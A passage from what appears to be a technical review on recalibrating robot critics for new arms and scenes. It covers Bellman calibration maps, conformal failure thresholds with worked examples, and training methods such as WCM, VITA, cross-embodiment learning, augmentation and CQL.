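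E[R + γ·V(S′) | V(S) = v] = v

Among all states with a value of 0.80, the next reward plus the discounted next value must average 0.80. To correct a critic V̂ that fails this condition, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Record steps in the new setting, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. Compute the old critic's value for both states of every step.
3. Start with a map g₀ that leaves all values unchanged.
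4. For each step, compute the target r + γ·g_k(V̂(s′)).
5. Fit a new map g_(k+1) that predicts these targets from V̂(s).
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the map settles.

The fit in step 5 minimises a weighted sum over the recorded steps:

Σ_i w_i · [g(V̂(s_i)) − (r_i + γ·g_k(V̂(s_i′)))]²

The algorithm repeats because each new map changes the targets. In the cup example, with γ = 1, a separate bin for each situation and enough steps to measure how often the arm moves on, the values develop like this:

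| Situation | Old value | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gripper beside the cup | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Loose grasp | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Firm grasp | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cup above the shelf | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The first round corrects the last stage, where the data contain real outcomes, and each later round carries the correction one stage back. The laboratory can therefore use interrupted attempts. It still needs some steps from above the shelf, because the other three values depend on the value there. The paper's proofs assume a discount below 1, but the values in this example converge without one because every attempt ends.

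The weights w_i matter when another policy produced the data. Each weight is the probability of the recorded action under the policy of interest, divided by its probability under the policy that acted. Suppose the new policy lifts slowly 80% of the time and the old one did so 40% of the time. A recorded slow lift then gets a weight of 2, and a fast one gets a weight of 1/3. Van der Laan and Kallus cap the weights at 20 because a few rare actions could otherwise dominate the fit.

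For many robot policies, nobody can compute these weights directly. VLAs often generate actions by diffusion or flow matching, which turn random noise into a movement over several steps. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) point out in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that the likelihood of a given action is unknown for such policies. Running the policy of interest on the new arm avoids the problem, because every weight is then 1.

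The data used to fit the map should also be separate from the data used to train the critic. A critic's errors are usually smaller on its own training data, so a map fitted there would correct too little. When all the data come from one setting, van der Laan and Kallus use cross-fitting. They divide the data into five parts, train a critic on four of them and compute its values on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, then pool the held-out values and fit one map to them. To evaluate a new state, they apply the map to all five critics' values and take the median. A laboratory with a finished critic and new rollouts already has separate data.

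An isotonic map can merge different values in each round, which breaks the paper's guarantee for value error. The paper recommends a hybrid that runs one isotonic fit, keeps the resulting groups as fixed bins, and then continues with the histogram version.

### A correction from 100 new steps

The experiment closest to a change of setting started with a critic trained on 2,000 steps under an old reward. The researchers then changed the reward to 2.0 + 1.5 times the old one and fitted linear and isotonic maps to 100 new steps. Over 100 repetitions, the linear map reduced the squared error of the values to 63% of its uncorrected level, which means the typical error fell by about a fifth. The linear map helped in 97% of the repetitions. The isotonic map reduced the squared error equally well.

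The experiment used short lists of numbers as states and three possible actions, not a robot, and kept the dynamics and the policy the same. With both fixed, a linear change in reward changes every true value linearly, so a linear correction was certain to have the right form. A new arm that drops cups changes the dynamics, and the new true value need not be any function of the old one.

van der Laan and Kallus also corrected frozen Q-functions for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose body did not change. The hybrid map reduced the Bellman calibration error to 79% of its original size, but the average squared gap between Q and its one-step targets stayed almost the same. Neither measure compares Q with the true values. For this better-trained Q-function, linear and purely isotonic maps could make calibration worse. A laboratory should therefore keep some rollouts out of the fit and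 check that the corrected values beat the old ones on them.

### Stopping by cost or by rank

Some stopping rules need corrected values. Suppose placing a cup on the shelf earns a reward of 3 and dropping it earns −2. If the probability of success is p, the expected reward for continuing is 3p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.4. The laboratory's uncorrected critic never outputs a value below 0.45, so a rule that stops at 0.4 or below would never stop the new arm.

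Other rules raise an alarm only when an attempt looks worse than successful attempts usually do. They need a score that ranks attempts well, and applying the same strictly increasing function to every score doesn't change their alarms. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold for such a rule by counting held-out scores.

Suppose the laboratory records 19 successful attempts by its policy on the new arm. It scores each attempt as 1 minus the lowest value the critic gave after the gripper closed on the cup, so a high score is a bad sign. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the 18th as the limit. If the two lowest of these values were 0.31 and 0.38, the 18th score is 0.62, and the robot stops whenever the value after a grasp falls below 0.38.

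Now consider one more successful attempt under the same conditions. If the 20 attempts are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. It exceeds the limit only if it ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%. For n calibration attempts and an error rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest score, where k is the following number rounded up:

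k = (n + 1)·(1 − α)

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses this rule. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, it gives k = 18. For a 5% error rate (α = 0.05), it gives k = 19, so the limit is the highest score. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) uses 19 successful rollouts per task and a 5% rate. With 18 rollouts, k would still be 19, which is more than the number of scores, so no limit could meet the target.

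The extra 1 in n + 1 matters in small samples. With ten attempts, the plain 90% quantile is the ninth smallest score, which a new success exceeds about 18% of the time (2 in 11). *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector, uses this uncorrected quantile and therefore describes its error level as approximate. *Foresight* (2026) chooses the α that best balances detected failures against false alarms, rather than fixing it in advance, which requires recorded failures as well as successes.

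### What the 10% covers

The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 attempts that the laboratory might have drawn. The rate for any one set can be higher or lower, and there is about an 8% chance that it exceeds 20%. More calibration attempts reduce this variation.

Collecting successes can also take many attempts. The new arm succeeds only once in ten attempts from beside the cup, so 19 successes would take about 190.

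The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. If the critic produced random numbers, the limit would still stop 10% of successful attempts, but it would catch only 10% of failures. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* instead calibrates on trajectories in which the robot spilled something. The score is high when the model gave a low chance of failure to the action that caused the spill. The resulting limit catches a new spill of the same kind with a chosen probability, but it does not bound the number of false alarms. When an arm usually fails, 19 failures are much easier to collect than 19 successes.

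A single limit for the whole attempt wastes information, because a value of 0.4 is normal at the start and alarming near the end. *Foresight* and the stopping rule of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore use a limit for each time step. In *Foresight*, where s_t is the failure score at step t, the limit is:

δ_t = μ_t + q·σ_t

Here μ_t is the average score of successful attempts at that step, and σ_t measures their usual spread. For each calibration attempt, the method finds the largest value of (s_t − μ_t)/σ_t at any step, and q is a quantile of these maxima. Using one number per attempt avoids treating its correlated frames as separate trials. Römer, Kobras and colleagues compute the average from one half of the calibration attempts and the width from the other half, so that no attempt is compared with an average it helped to set.

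Limits tied to time steps stop working when the robot's speed changes. An arm running at half speed is only halfway through a successful attempt at the time step when it would have finished at full speed. Its value will be below the old limit for that step, and the alarm will stop an attempt in which nothing is wrong.

### How a new scene breaks exchangeability

If the 19 calibration attempts come from the old table and the next one from the new table, the 20 attempts are no longer exchangeable. Suppose a new lamp lowers every value by 0.10. With the limit at 0.38, the robot stops on successful attempts whose lowest value would have been below 0.48 under the old lamp. If five of the 19 calibration attempts went below 0.48, the false-alarm rate rises from 10% to about 25%.

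Values that are too high are more dangerous than values that are too low, because the alarm then misses failures. The laboratory's critic gives the new arm's loose grasps a value of 0.60, well above the limit, although seven in ten of them fail. The laboratory would see few false alarms and could mistake this for a good sign.

The conditions can also change slowly. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave as reasons the guarantee does not strictly hold once a robot is in use. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors VLAs, calibrates its limits on familiar tasks and applies them to new ones. Its failure scores for successful attempts looked similar on familiar and new tasks, which suggests that the limits carried over. This result covers only one score on one set of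 tasks, so a laboratory would have to repeat the comparison for its own critic.

### BOKBO: a calibrated option to do nothing

Some tests have measured the limits of such a guarantee. They use scores that describe a policy or its actions, so their error rates do not apply to a value function. The counting argument works for any score, including a value function's output, provided conditions stay the same.

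Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, study a VLA that proposes several candidate movements and executes the one a selector chooses. The candidates may all be unsafe, so *BOKBO* adds the option to execute none. A small network, similar to a Q-function for one kind of failure, predicts from the images, the candidate and the task whether the movement will exceed a force limit. The robot executes the movement only if the predicted risk is below a threshold.

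Singh and colleagues set the threshold with conformal risk control, which limits the average rate of a chosen error. They pick the loosest threshold for which the share of calibration decisions that are both executed and unsafe stays below ε − 1/(n + 1). With ε = 0.05 and 75 decisions, this ceiling is 3.7%, which allows two unsafe executions. With 375 decisions, the ceiling allows 17.

The policy was OpenVLA-OFT on simulated LIBERO tasks, and the researchers created the candidates by adding random noise of size 0.02 to 0.20 to its action. Without the option to abstain, 8.6% of executed movements were unsafe. The table shows the results with that option, over many random splits of the data into training, calibration and test sets.

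| Test condition | Median share of executed movements that were unsafe | Divisions with at most 5% unsafe | Decisions executed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| Temperature setting raised from 0.1 to 0.2 | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Five objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Noise of 0.25, outside the calibrated range | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

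The median stayed below 5% under three shifts. Singh and colleagues count four by including the unshifted condition. When the noise left the calibrated range, the median rose above 5%, reaching 5.4% at a noise of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. At 0.25, the robot also executed more of its decisions than before, so an operator watching only how often it abstained would have seen no warning.

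The guarantee is weaker than the one in the paper's theorem. The threshold rule limits unsafe executions as a share of all decisions, while the theorem concerns their share of executed movements. If the robot executes 78% of its decisions, a 5% limit across all decisions allows 6.4% of executed movements to be unsafe. If the score were unrelated to safety and the robot executed a random half of its decisions, unsafe executions would make up 4.3% of all decisions, which satisfies the rule, but 8.6% of executed movements. This difference may explain why disagreement among the candidates, which had almost no relation to safety, met the 5% target in only 12% of the divisions.

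None of the three shifts changed the robot's body. The nearest equivalent is a change of policy. Singh and colleagues applied a predictor trained on OpenVLA-OFT to another VLA, π0-FAST, and the predictor met the target in only 42% of the divisions. A predictor trained and calibrated on π0-FAST met it in 84%. New tasks were also difficult. With training on seven tasks, the median unsafe share on the other three was 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%.

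Setting a separate threshold for each task helped when all the tasks had calibration data. For the worst task, the share of divisions that met the target rose from 71% to 93%, while the share of decisions executed fell from 80% to 74%. A laboratory with several arms could also set a threshold for each arm. At a 5% rate, each arm would need at least 19 calibration decisions, and preferably many more.

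The definition of the error also needs checking on a new robot. With a single force limit of 50 newtons, 45% of movements counted as unsafe, because people demonstrating some of the tasks regularly pressed harder than that. Setting limits for each task based on the demonstrators' forces reduced this share to 8.6%. A gripper that normally presses harder would need new limits before anyone labels its attempts.

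In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a vision-language model scores candidate actions, and conformal prediction uses the scores to build a set that contains a suitable option with a chosen probability. If the set contains several options, the robot can hold off and ask the user which one to take.

### Policy uncertainty and the success rate

Römer and colleagues tested how well a flow-based policy's uncertainty indicates its success. They fine-tuned two copies of a policy on the same data in different random orders and measured how much the copies disagreed about the direction of each step from random noise to an action.

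On ten long LIBERO tasks, policies tended to succeed less often when the disagreement at the start of a task was higher. The rank correlation, with its sign reversed, was 0.71 for SmolVLA, 0.53 for X-VLA and 0.44 for FastWAM, where 1 would mean that success always falls as uncertainty rises. The spread of a single policy's actions predicted success less well, with correlations of 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29. The negative value means that FastWAM's spread tended to be higher on tasks where it succeeded more often.

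With thresholds set from 10 to 20 successful rollouts per task, the disagreement score detected failures with a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 64% for the next best method. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms. It raised no alarm on 81% of successful attempts, compared with only 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar images. A policy may be able to handle an unfamiliar image, so unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to stop the policy or distrust a predicted value.

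The detector of Römer, Kobras and colleagues raises an alarm only when the image is unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. Because it requires both signs, its false-alarm rate is no higher than with either sign alone. But for a value function on a new arm, the same combination would miss a weak gripper, because the images look familiar. An engineer could instead stop the robot when either the value is low or the image is unfamiliar, and set each limit to a 5% false-alarm rate so that the total is at most 10%.

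### Which attempts to calibrate on

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) shows that calibrated scores can respond very differently to the same change. STAC, the failure detector mentioned earlier, compares the movements a policy plans at one moment with those it plans a moment later, and adds up the differences over the attempt. In a simulated task where two arms had to close a box, changing the box's size cut the policy's success rate from 91% to 41%. STAC raised no alarm on 94% of successful attempts with the usual boxes and 93% with the resized ones. Three detectors that compare image features raised no alarm on at least 95% of successful attempts with the usual boxes, but raised one on every successful attempt with a resized box. Nobody has run this comparison for a critic, which takes images as input but should respond only to what affects success.

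The researchers calibrated STAC on 50 successful rollouts for each simulated task. Calibrating on the policy's training demonstrations instead caused the extra false alarms described earlier. According to the researchers, a policy trained by imitation predicts less accurately in the states it reaches by itself than in those its teachers reached, so its plans are less consistent even when it succeeds. A critic calibrated on demonstrations would probably raise extra false alarms too. An operator moves the cup steadily to the shelf, while the policy hesitates and adjusts its grip, so its successful attempts contain dips in value that the demonstrations lack.

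The choice of calibration rollouts also determines what counts as normal for the alarm. The researchers removed attempts in which the policy succeeded in an unacceptable way, for example by damaging the box's lids, because the alarm might otherwise fail to flag such damage later. A laboratory calibrating the alarm on the new arm has to decide whether to include attempts in which the arm drops the cup and picks it up again. If it leaves them out, the alarm will tend to stop the robot during recoveries that would have succeeded, and the 10% limit on false alarms will not cover those attempts.

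## Training critics that transfer better

Recalibration maps and stopping thresholds leave the critic's weights unchanged, so a critic that ranks two grasps wrongly on the new arm will still rank them wrongly. A lab that can retrain the critic can change its training data, its loss, or how its weights adapt during an attempt. Most experiments on these changes measure the success rate of the resulting policy. Some measure how well the critic ranks attempts or frames, but very few compare its values with the returns that follow.

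### Recorded failures

A critic trained only on successes may output 1 in every state. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robotic reward models score bad behaviour too highly because too few failures are recorded. They want laboratories to stop discarding recordings of failures.

The evidence comes from three models. ReWiND is trained on successful demonstrations and on artificial failures made by shuffling or distorting them. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, here GPT-5, to score each frame. Robo-Dopamine, which also appears in RoboValue, is a vision-language model fine-tuned on automatically generated progress labels.

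The recordings came from RoboArena, a benchmark run at several sites. An evaluator chooses a task, runs several unnamed policies on the same robot from similar starting positions, and scores each attempt from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues summed each model's scores over the frames of each attempt. They calculated ordering accuracy, the share of pairs in which the attempt with the higher human score also had the higher total.

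The three models had accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking and placing objects, but only 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard, where guessing would give 0.50. In one recording, a robot knocked a lid into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid. In another, it spilled nuts beside a plate. The models' scores kept rising during both failures.

Tian and colleagues describe this as poor calibration, although ordering accuracy measures only rank. Adding up frame scores also favours long recordings unless all the videos have the same number of frames. A 100-frame success that averages 0.6 per frame totals 60, while a 300-frame failure that averages 0.3 totals 90.

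The researchers tested whether failure data helps by adding examples to GVL's prompt without retraining the model. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures raised ordering accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing. On pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10%, but only when the prompt also included a score for each frame of a failed attempt.

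Nobody had true scores for those frames, so the researchers had GVL score the same pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human preference. They then used the worse attempt's scores as the example.

These results show improved ordering, but they don't show that calibration improved. The failure descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the same tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether failures from one task or robot would help on another. The experiment also tested only prompting, and training on failures could work differently.

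A laboratory that has recorded only successes can't measure how often its critic produces false positives, which are bad attempts with high scores. The paper makes this more general argument in response to a possible objection that better uncertainty estimates would be preferable to more failure data.

Calibration also depends on the share of failures in the training data. Suppose the new arm makes 100 firm grasps and 50 lead to success. If an operator then stages 100 drops after firm grasps, 50 of the 200 recordings end in success. A critic trained on all of them would learn a value of 0.25 for a firm grasp, although the policy succeeds after 0.50 of them. The staged drops give the critic examples of failure, but their number doesn't reflect how often the policy fails.

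Fei and colleagues trained a critic on such a mixture of 5,000 successful and 2,000 failed simulated recordings. Half of the failures were random movements, and half were near misses, in which the arm reached for a slightly wrong position. On new recordings of near misses, the critic's value rose and then fell, as it should. This is evidence of better ordering of values within an attempt, but the researchers chose the 71% success rate in the training data, so it doesn't reflect any policy's performance. A laboratory could use staged failures to improve the ordering and then fit a recalibration map to the policy's own rollouts.

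### Predicting the next observation

A return gives the critic only one number to learn from at each frame, and it can often fit that number using irrelevant details such as the colour of a tablecloth. The World Critic Model (WCM), built by Fei and colleagues, also has to predict what the robot will observe next. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns each of the last K images into features z.
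2. A transformer, a network that relates the items in a sequence, combines these features and the instruction into a summary h_t.
3. One output layer computes the value V̂_t from h_t.
4. Another part of the network uses h_t, the action a_t and the current features z_t to predict the features of the next image, ẑ_(t+1).

The loss for one step is:

L = (V̂_t − G_t)² + λ·‖ẑ_(t+1) − z_(t+1)‖² + η·L_SIGReg

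The second term measures the prediction error, and λ sets its weight. The encoder could make this error zero by giving every image the same features. The third term, weighted by η, prevents this by pushing the features towards a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction. The researchers leave out this third term when they train in a simulator with the VLA's own image encoder.

The prediction task plausibly helps in new scenes because the network predicts how the current features will change. A tablecloth stays the same from one frame to the next, so it contributes little to that change, but the network has to represent the gripper and the cup to predict their motion.

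Fei and colleagues trained three VLAs on simulated tasks with WCM as the critic, then tested the policies in familiar and altered conditions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Familiar, ordinary critic | Familiar, WCM | Altered, ordinary critic | Altered, WCM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 39.3 | 51.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.9 | 91.9 | 49.3 | 64.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.7 | 99.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |

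WCM helped the two π policies more in altered conditions than in familiar ones, but OpenVLA-OFT gained less than a point in altered conditions. All these numbers measure policy performance. A policy can become more robust because its critic gave better feedback during training, even if that critic's values would be unreliable in the altered scene.

Giving the critic several frames without the prediction task did not reliably help. With the prediction task, three frames worked best on average, perhaps because they can show acceleration as well as speed. Values of λ between 0.3 and 0.5 gave the best results. Across the values tested, success varied by 10.6 percentage points in altered conditions and 2.7 in familiar ones, so a laboratory that tunes λ only in familiar conditions could miss most of its effect.

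The researchers also replaced the ordinary critic with a value of 0 for every image. Policies trained this way succeeded more often in altered conditions than policies trained with the ordinary critic, and about as often in familiar ones. With the ordinary critic, success in altered conditions rose at first, then fell as training continued. Both results suggest that the ordinary critic had overfitted to the familiar images. The researchers saw no such fall in the first 500 training steps with WCM, but they do not claim that WCM always prevents it.

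On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 succeeded in 255 of 350 attempts across seven tasks after training with WCM, compared with 220 after training with a critic that read single frames. In cloth folding, the single-frame critic encouraged the arm to press into the table, because a low gripper often came before a successful grasp and one frame did not show that the table was blocking it. WCM's value dropped during such collisions. This suggests that WCM ranks the moments within an attempt more accurately, but these tests used the same robot and tasks as training.

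The most direct evidence about values in new settings comes from heatmaps. Fei and colleagues placed the robot at 1,000 random positions within its reach and plotted the critic's value for the image recorded at each one. They did this for three changes of setting, such as from LIBERO to LIBERO-Plus. In the new settings, the ordinary critic's values lost contrast, and a few positions got extremely high or low values. WCM kept more contrast and had fewer outliers.

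More contrast in a heatmap does not prove that the critic ranks positions more accurately, because the researchers did not measure the true value at those positions. A flat map could be correct if the policy failed from every position in the new scene. Each critic also trained alongside its own policy, so the true values behind the two maps may differ. The heatmaps support the claim that WCM reacts less erratically to new images, but they do not measure calibration.

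WCM's value can also miss hidden changes in the robot. Only the part that predicts the next image receives the action, so the value layer receives information about how the arm moved but not what the policy commanded. It cannot directly distinguish a weak motor from a small command. The prediction error could reveal the difference, because the predicted image depends on the command. A laboratory could monitor that error on a new arm, although Fei and colleagues did not test this use.

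### Updating the critic during an attempt

Ziakas and Russo (2025), in *VITA*, change part of a progress model while it watches an attempt. Their model uses CLIP, a frozen encoder for images and text, to turn each frame and the instruction into features z_t. A small module f with weights θ processes these features, and a final layer h outputs the value. For every new frame, the model performs three operations:

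1. It computes the reconstruction loss ‖f(P_K·z_t; θ_(t−1)) − P_V·z_t‖².
2. It changes the weights by one gradient step: θ_t = θ_(t−1) − η·∇loss.
3. It outputs the value V_t = h(f(P_Q·z_t; θ_t)).

The matrices P_K, P_V and P_Q produce three versions of the same features. The reconstruction loss needs no reward or label because f only has to turn one version into another. The researchers trained the matrices, the starting weights and the final layer so that the value would be close to t/T after each update. They used 2,986 demonstrations, all from one type of arm in four toy kitchens.

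The changing weights also act as a memory. Suppose a model has one weight, f(x) = θ·x, with an input of 1, a target of 0.6 and a starting weight of 0.4. With η = 0.1, the first update moves the weight to 0.44, and two more identical frames move it to 0.47 and then 0.50. If the output equals the weight, the value rises while the robot stands still.

VITA could therefore learn to track elapsed time, which would raise its value-order correlation (VOC). The table compares VITA with a recurrent network, which stores its memory in temporary activations while its weights stay fixed. The last column shows results for VITA when its weights are reset to their starting values before every frame.

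| Test | VITA | Recurrent network | VITA, reset at every frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar robot and kitchens | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.19 |
| New scene, pick and place | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| New scenes, folding cloth | 0.61 to 0.71 | 0.67 to 0.73 | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| New scene, sweeping | 0.49 | 0.43 | −0.02 |
| New robot, pick and place | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| New robot, stacking | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
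| New robot and scene, stacking | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| New robot and scene, drawer | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

VITA scored higher than the recurrent network on six of the ten datasets, but their averages were almost identical, at 0.689 and 0.692. Memory matters for VOC, but updating the weights offers little advantage over an ordinary recurrent network.

The high scores on the new robot do not show how much the memory tracks the task rather than elapsed time. Ziakas and Russo partly address this by comparing demonstrations with recordings from a heavily randomised controller. VITA's average VOC was higher for the demonstrations than for each of the five sets of randomised recordings. The recurrent network's was higher for the demonstrations in four of the five comparisons. A critic that only counted time would score 1 on every recording, so VITA must also respond to something else. Playing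 the recordings backwards, as RoboValue does, would be a stricter test.

The researchers also used VITA's values as rewards for training policies on ten simulated tasks. These policies scored 0.815, compared with 0.779 for policies trained on the simulator's hand-written reward. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that VITA's values produce better policies.

None of these tests measures calibration, and the update rule gives little reason to expect calibration to improve. The reconstruction loss never includes the outcome of an attempt, so if the new arm drops half its cups, nothing in the loss pushes the model's values down. At best, the updates can help the model interpret new images and retain information about what has happened.

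Updating weights also makes the value sensitive to settings that would not affect a frozen critic. On familiar data, VOC fell from 0.78 to 0.51 with five updates per frame instead of one, and to 0.30 with η = 1. A camera with a higher frame rate would cause more updates for the same motion, so a laboratory should keep the frame rate fixed and collect calibration rollouts with updates on. Ziakas and Russo warn that updating a value function at every step could be unsafe on a working robot.

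Another approach keeps the learned function fixed and changes its input. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) uses a language model to infer a person's intention from preferred and non-preferred demonstrations. When a new object appears, the language model replaces it with a training object that has the same role. If the intention is to pack art supplies, it treats modelling clay as a paintbrush but treats a toothbrush as irrelevant. On simulated tasks with new objects, this improved accuracy at picking the preferred of two attempts by about 7% to 20% over the next best method.

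That result shows better ordering on new objects and layouts, not on new robots. It also concerns a reward function, for which the substitution makes sense. Packing clay may earn the same reward as packing a brush, but if the gripper drops clay more often, the expected return for clay is lower. A value function that treated the two objects as identical would not reflect that difference.

### One model for several robots

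A laboratory with several arms can train one critic on all of their data. In *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026), Abe, Osa and colleagues tested this idea on 16 simulated walking robots, nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. The data included a million recorded steps from each robot, and the network received a description of each robot's body, including its size, mass and the lengths of its parts.

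With expert data, the average score was 63.3 whether each robot had its own model or all 16 shared one. With data that was 70% suboptimal, taken from the early phase of training, sharing a model raised some robots' scores and sharply lowered others'. The table shows five of the robots. Gradient agreement is explained below.

| Robot | Legs | Trained alone | Trained with all 16 | Gradient agreement |
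| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 | 0.102 |
| Unitree Go1 | 4 | 14.5 | 40.1 | 0.118 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.0 | 47.8 | 0.070 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 | 0.097 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 | 0.088 |

A gradient lists how training would change each weight to reduce the loss. For two robots with gradients g₁ and g₂, agreement is the cosine of the angle between them:

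C = g₁·g₂ / (‖g₁‖·‖g₂‖)

A negative C means that a small update for one robot increases the other's loss. Abe and colleagues found that negative values became more common as the share of suboptimal data grew and as they added more varied robots. The table gives each robot's average C with all the others. Among robots whose score changed by more than 10 points, those with higher agreement tended to gain from sharing (correlation 0.82).

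Only six robots met that condition, so the correlation only weakly supports the explanation. ANYmal B had the lowest agreement of all 16 robots, yet sharing barely changed its score. Conflicting gradients are a plausible cause of the failures, but average agreement does not reliably predict which robots will do worse.

To reduce conflicts, the researchers described each robot as a graph of its torso, joints and feet and grouped robots with similar graphs. In each round, they updated the critic once on data from all robots, then updated the policy separately for each group. On the forward-walking data with 70% suboptimal steps, this raised the average score from 37.6 to 52.0. Ordinary training with the same number of policy updates and the same amount of data reached 44.2, so almost half the gain came from making more, smaller updates.

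Random groups of robots scored 38.7. Groups based on obvious body types, such as two-legged and four-legged robots, scored 34.5, which is worse than no grouping. Arms with the same number of joints therefore may not belong together.

These experiments show only that grouping improves policies for simulated walking. They do not show whether it improves values, because the researchers measured gradient conflict in the policy and kept one shared update for the critic. Gradients can also conflict in a critic. In the earlier example of a strong and a weak gripper that look the same to the critic, training stops at a value of 0.65 because the two squared-error gradients, −0.30 and +0.30, cancel.

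Separate updates for each gripper would only move the shared value back and forth. The critic needs either an input that distinguishes the grippers, such as a description of each one, or a separate output for each. The results in *MorFiC* suggest that how the network uses such a description also matters.

Failures help a critic learn what to score low, but the results also show that poor data from many different robots can make joint training worse. A laboratory that pools recordings should compare the shared critic with one trained only on the target arm, using rollouts from that arm.

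### Altered images with unchanged targets

Image augmentation is a cheaper way to prepare a critic for a new scene. During training, software changes the brightness of an image, shifts it by a few pixels or replaces the background. The critic has to give the altered image the same value as the original:

L = (V(o) − y)² + (V(o_altered) − y)²

The target y comes from the recorded return or, in TD training, from the original next image. If the software also altered the next image before computing the target, the critic's errors on the altered image would enter the target. Suppose a frozen copy of the critic gives the next image a value of 0.80, but only 0.60 after the software darkens it. With no reward in between and γ = 1, the earlier state's target would drop from 0.80 to 0.60 although the task had not changed.

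Keeping the same value target for an altered image is correct only if the alteration leaves the expected return unchanged. If the task involves a cup, cropping it out removes information that the value depends on. Turning a red cup blue changes the task if the instruction specifies the red one. Mirroring an image swaps left and right, so the action given to a Q-function must be mirrored too.

Removing the effect of the image can even make a value estimate less accurate. In the earlier example of a move to a new table and arm, the critic's value for a firm grasp fell from 0.80 to 0.70 because of the new image, while the true value fell to 0.50. Augmentation that removed the effect of the image would return the estimate to 0.80 and increase the error from 0.20 to 0.30, even though the critic processed images better.

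Painting a new arm over the old one in the training images would be riskier still, because if the value targets stayed the same, the critic would learn that the new arm succeeds as often as the old one. Edited images can help a critic recognise an unfamiliar arm, but the value targets have to come from attempts made with that arm.

Varied images also can't replace training on outcomes. Fei and colleagues trained π0.5 to imitate 16,800 simulated demonstrations with varied backgrounds, objects and positions. On a real arm, it failed in all 75 attempts to pick up the object. After reinforcement learning in simulation, it succeeded in 20 of 75. The experiment tested a policy rather than a critic trained on augmented images, so it shows only that visual variety was not enough for the policy to transfer.

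A laboratory can test an augmented critic as it would an ensemble, by comparing the critic's values for the same grasp under the old and new lighting. It can then check calibration on the policy's own rollouts.

### Conservative losses

Conservative losses make a critic more cautious about actions that the recorded data rarely contain. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for training Q. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *DiSA-IQL*, write it as:

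L_CQL = L_Q + α·(E_(a∼π)[Q(s, a)] − E_(a∼data)[Q(s, a)])

The first average uses actions that the policy proposes in recorded states, and the second uses the recorded actions. Minimising the loss lowers Q for the policy's actions and raises it for the recorded actions. The coefficient α controls the strength of this effect.

A small example shows what this does to calibration. Suppose a robot can grasp a cup from the left or the right, and both grasps have a true value of 0.70. The data contain the left grasp 80% of the time, but the policy now chooses each grasp half the time. If the ordinary loss is half the squared error, the targets are fixed and each Q-value can vary freely, the solution is:

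Q(a) = y(a) − α·(π(a)/β(a) − 1)

In this formula, y(a) is the target, π(a) is how often the policy chooses the action, and β(a) is how often the action appears in the data. With α = 0.1, the two values become:

| Grasp | Share of data | Share of policy's choices | True value | CQL value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The average value under the policy falls from 0.70 to 0.64, so the critic is more cautious, as intended. But it is now miscalibrated on the source robot, and it ranks the left grasp higher only because that grasp is more common in the data. In TD training, these distorted values also enter the targets for earlier states.

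CQL is useful when a robot would otherwise take a wildly overestimated action, but it is a poor way to correct values for a new arm. Its penalty compares actions in recorded states and uses no information about a new lamp or a weak gripper. If the penalty lowers a firm grasp's value from 0.80 to the new arm's true 0.50, the match is a coincidence, and the same α may be wrong for every other state.

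Caution can also make the policy worse. In a study by He and colleagues, controllers for a simulated soft snake robot learned to reach a target. With targets from the training region, a CQL policy succeeded in 65.8% of attempts. Implicit Q-learning, which avoids valuing actions outside the data, reached 93.3%, and plain imitation reached 99.2%. The researchers note that more tuning might help CQL. These results measure how well the policies performed in a familiar setting, so they don't show whether any of the critics was calibrated.

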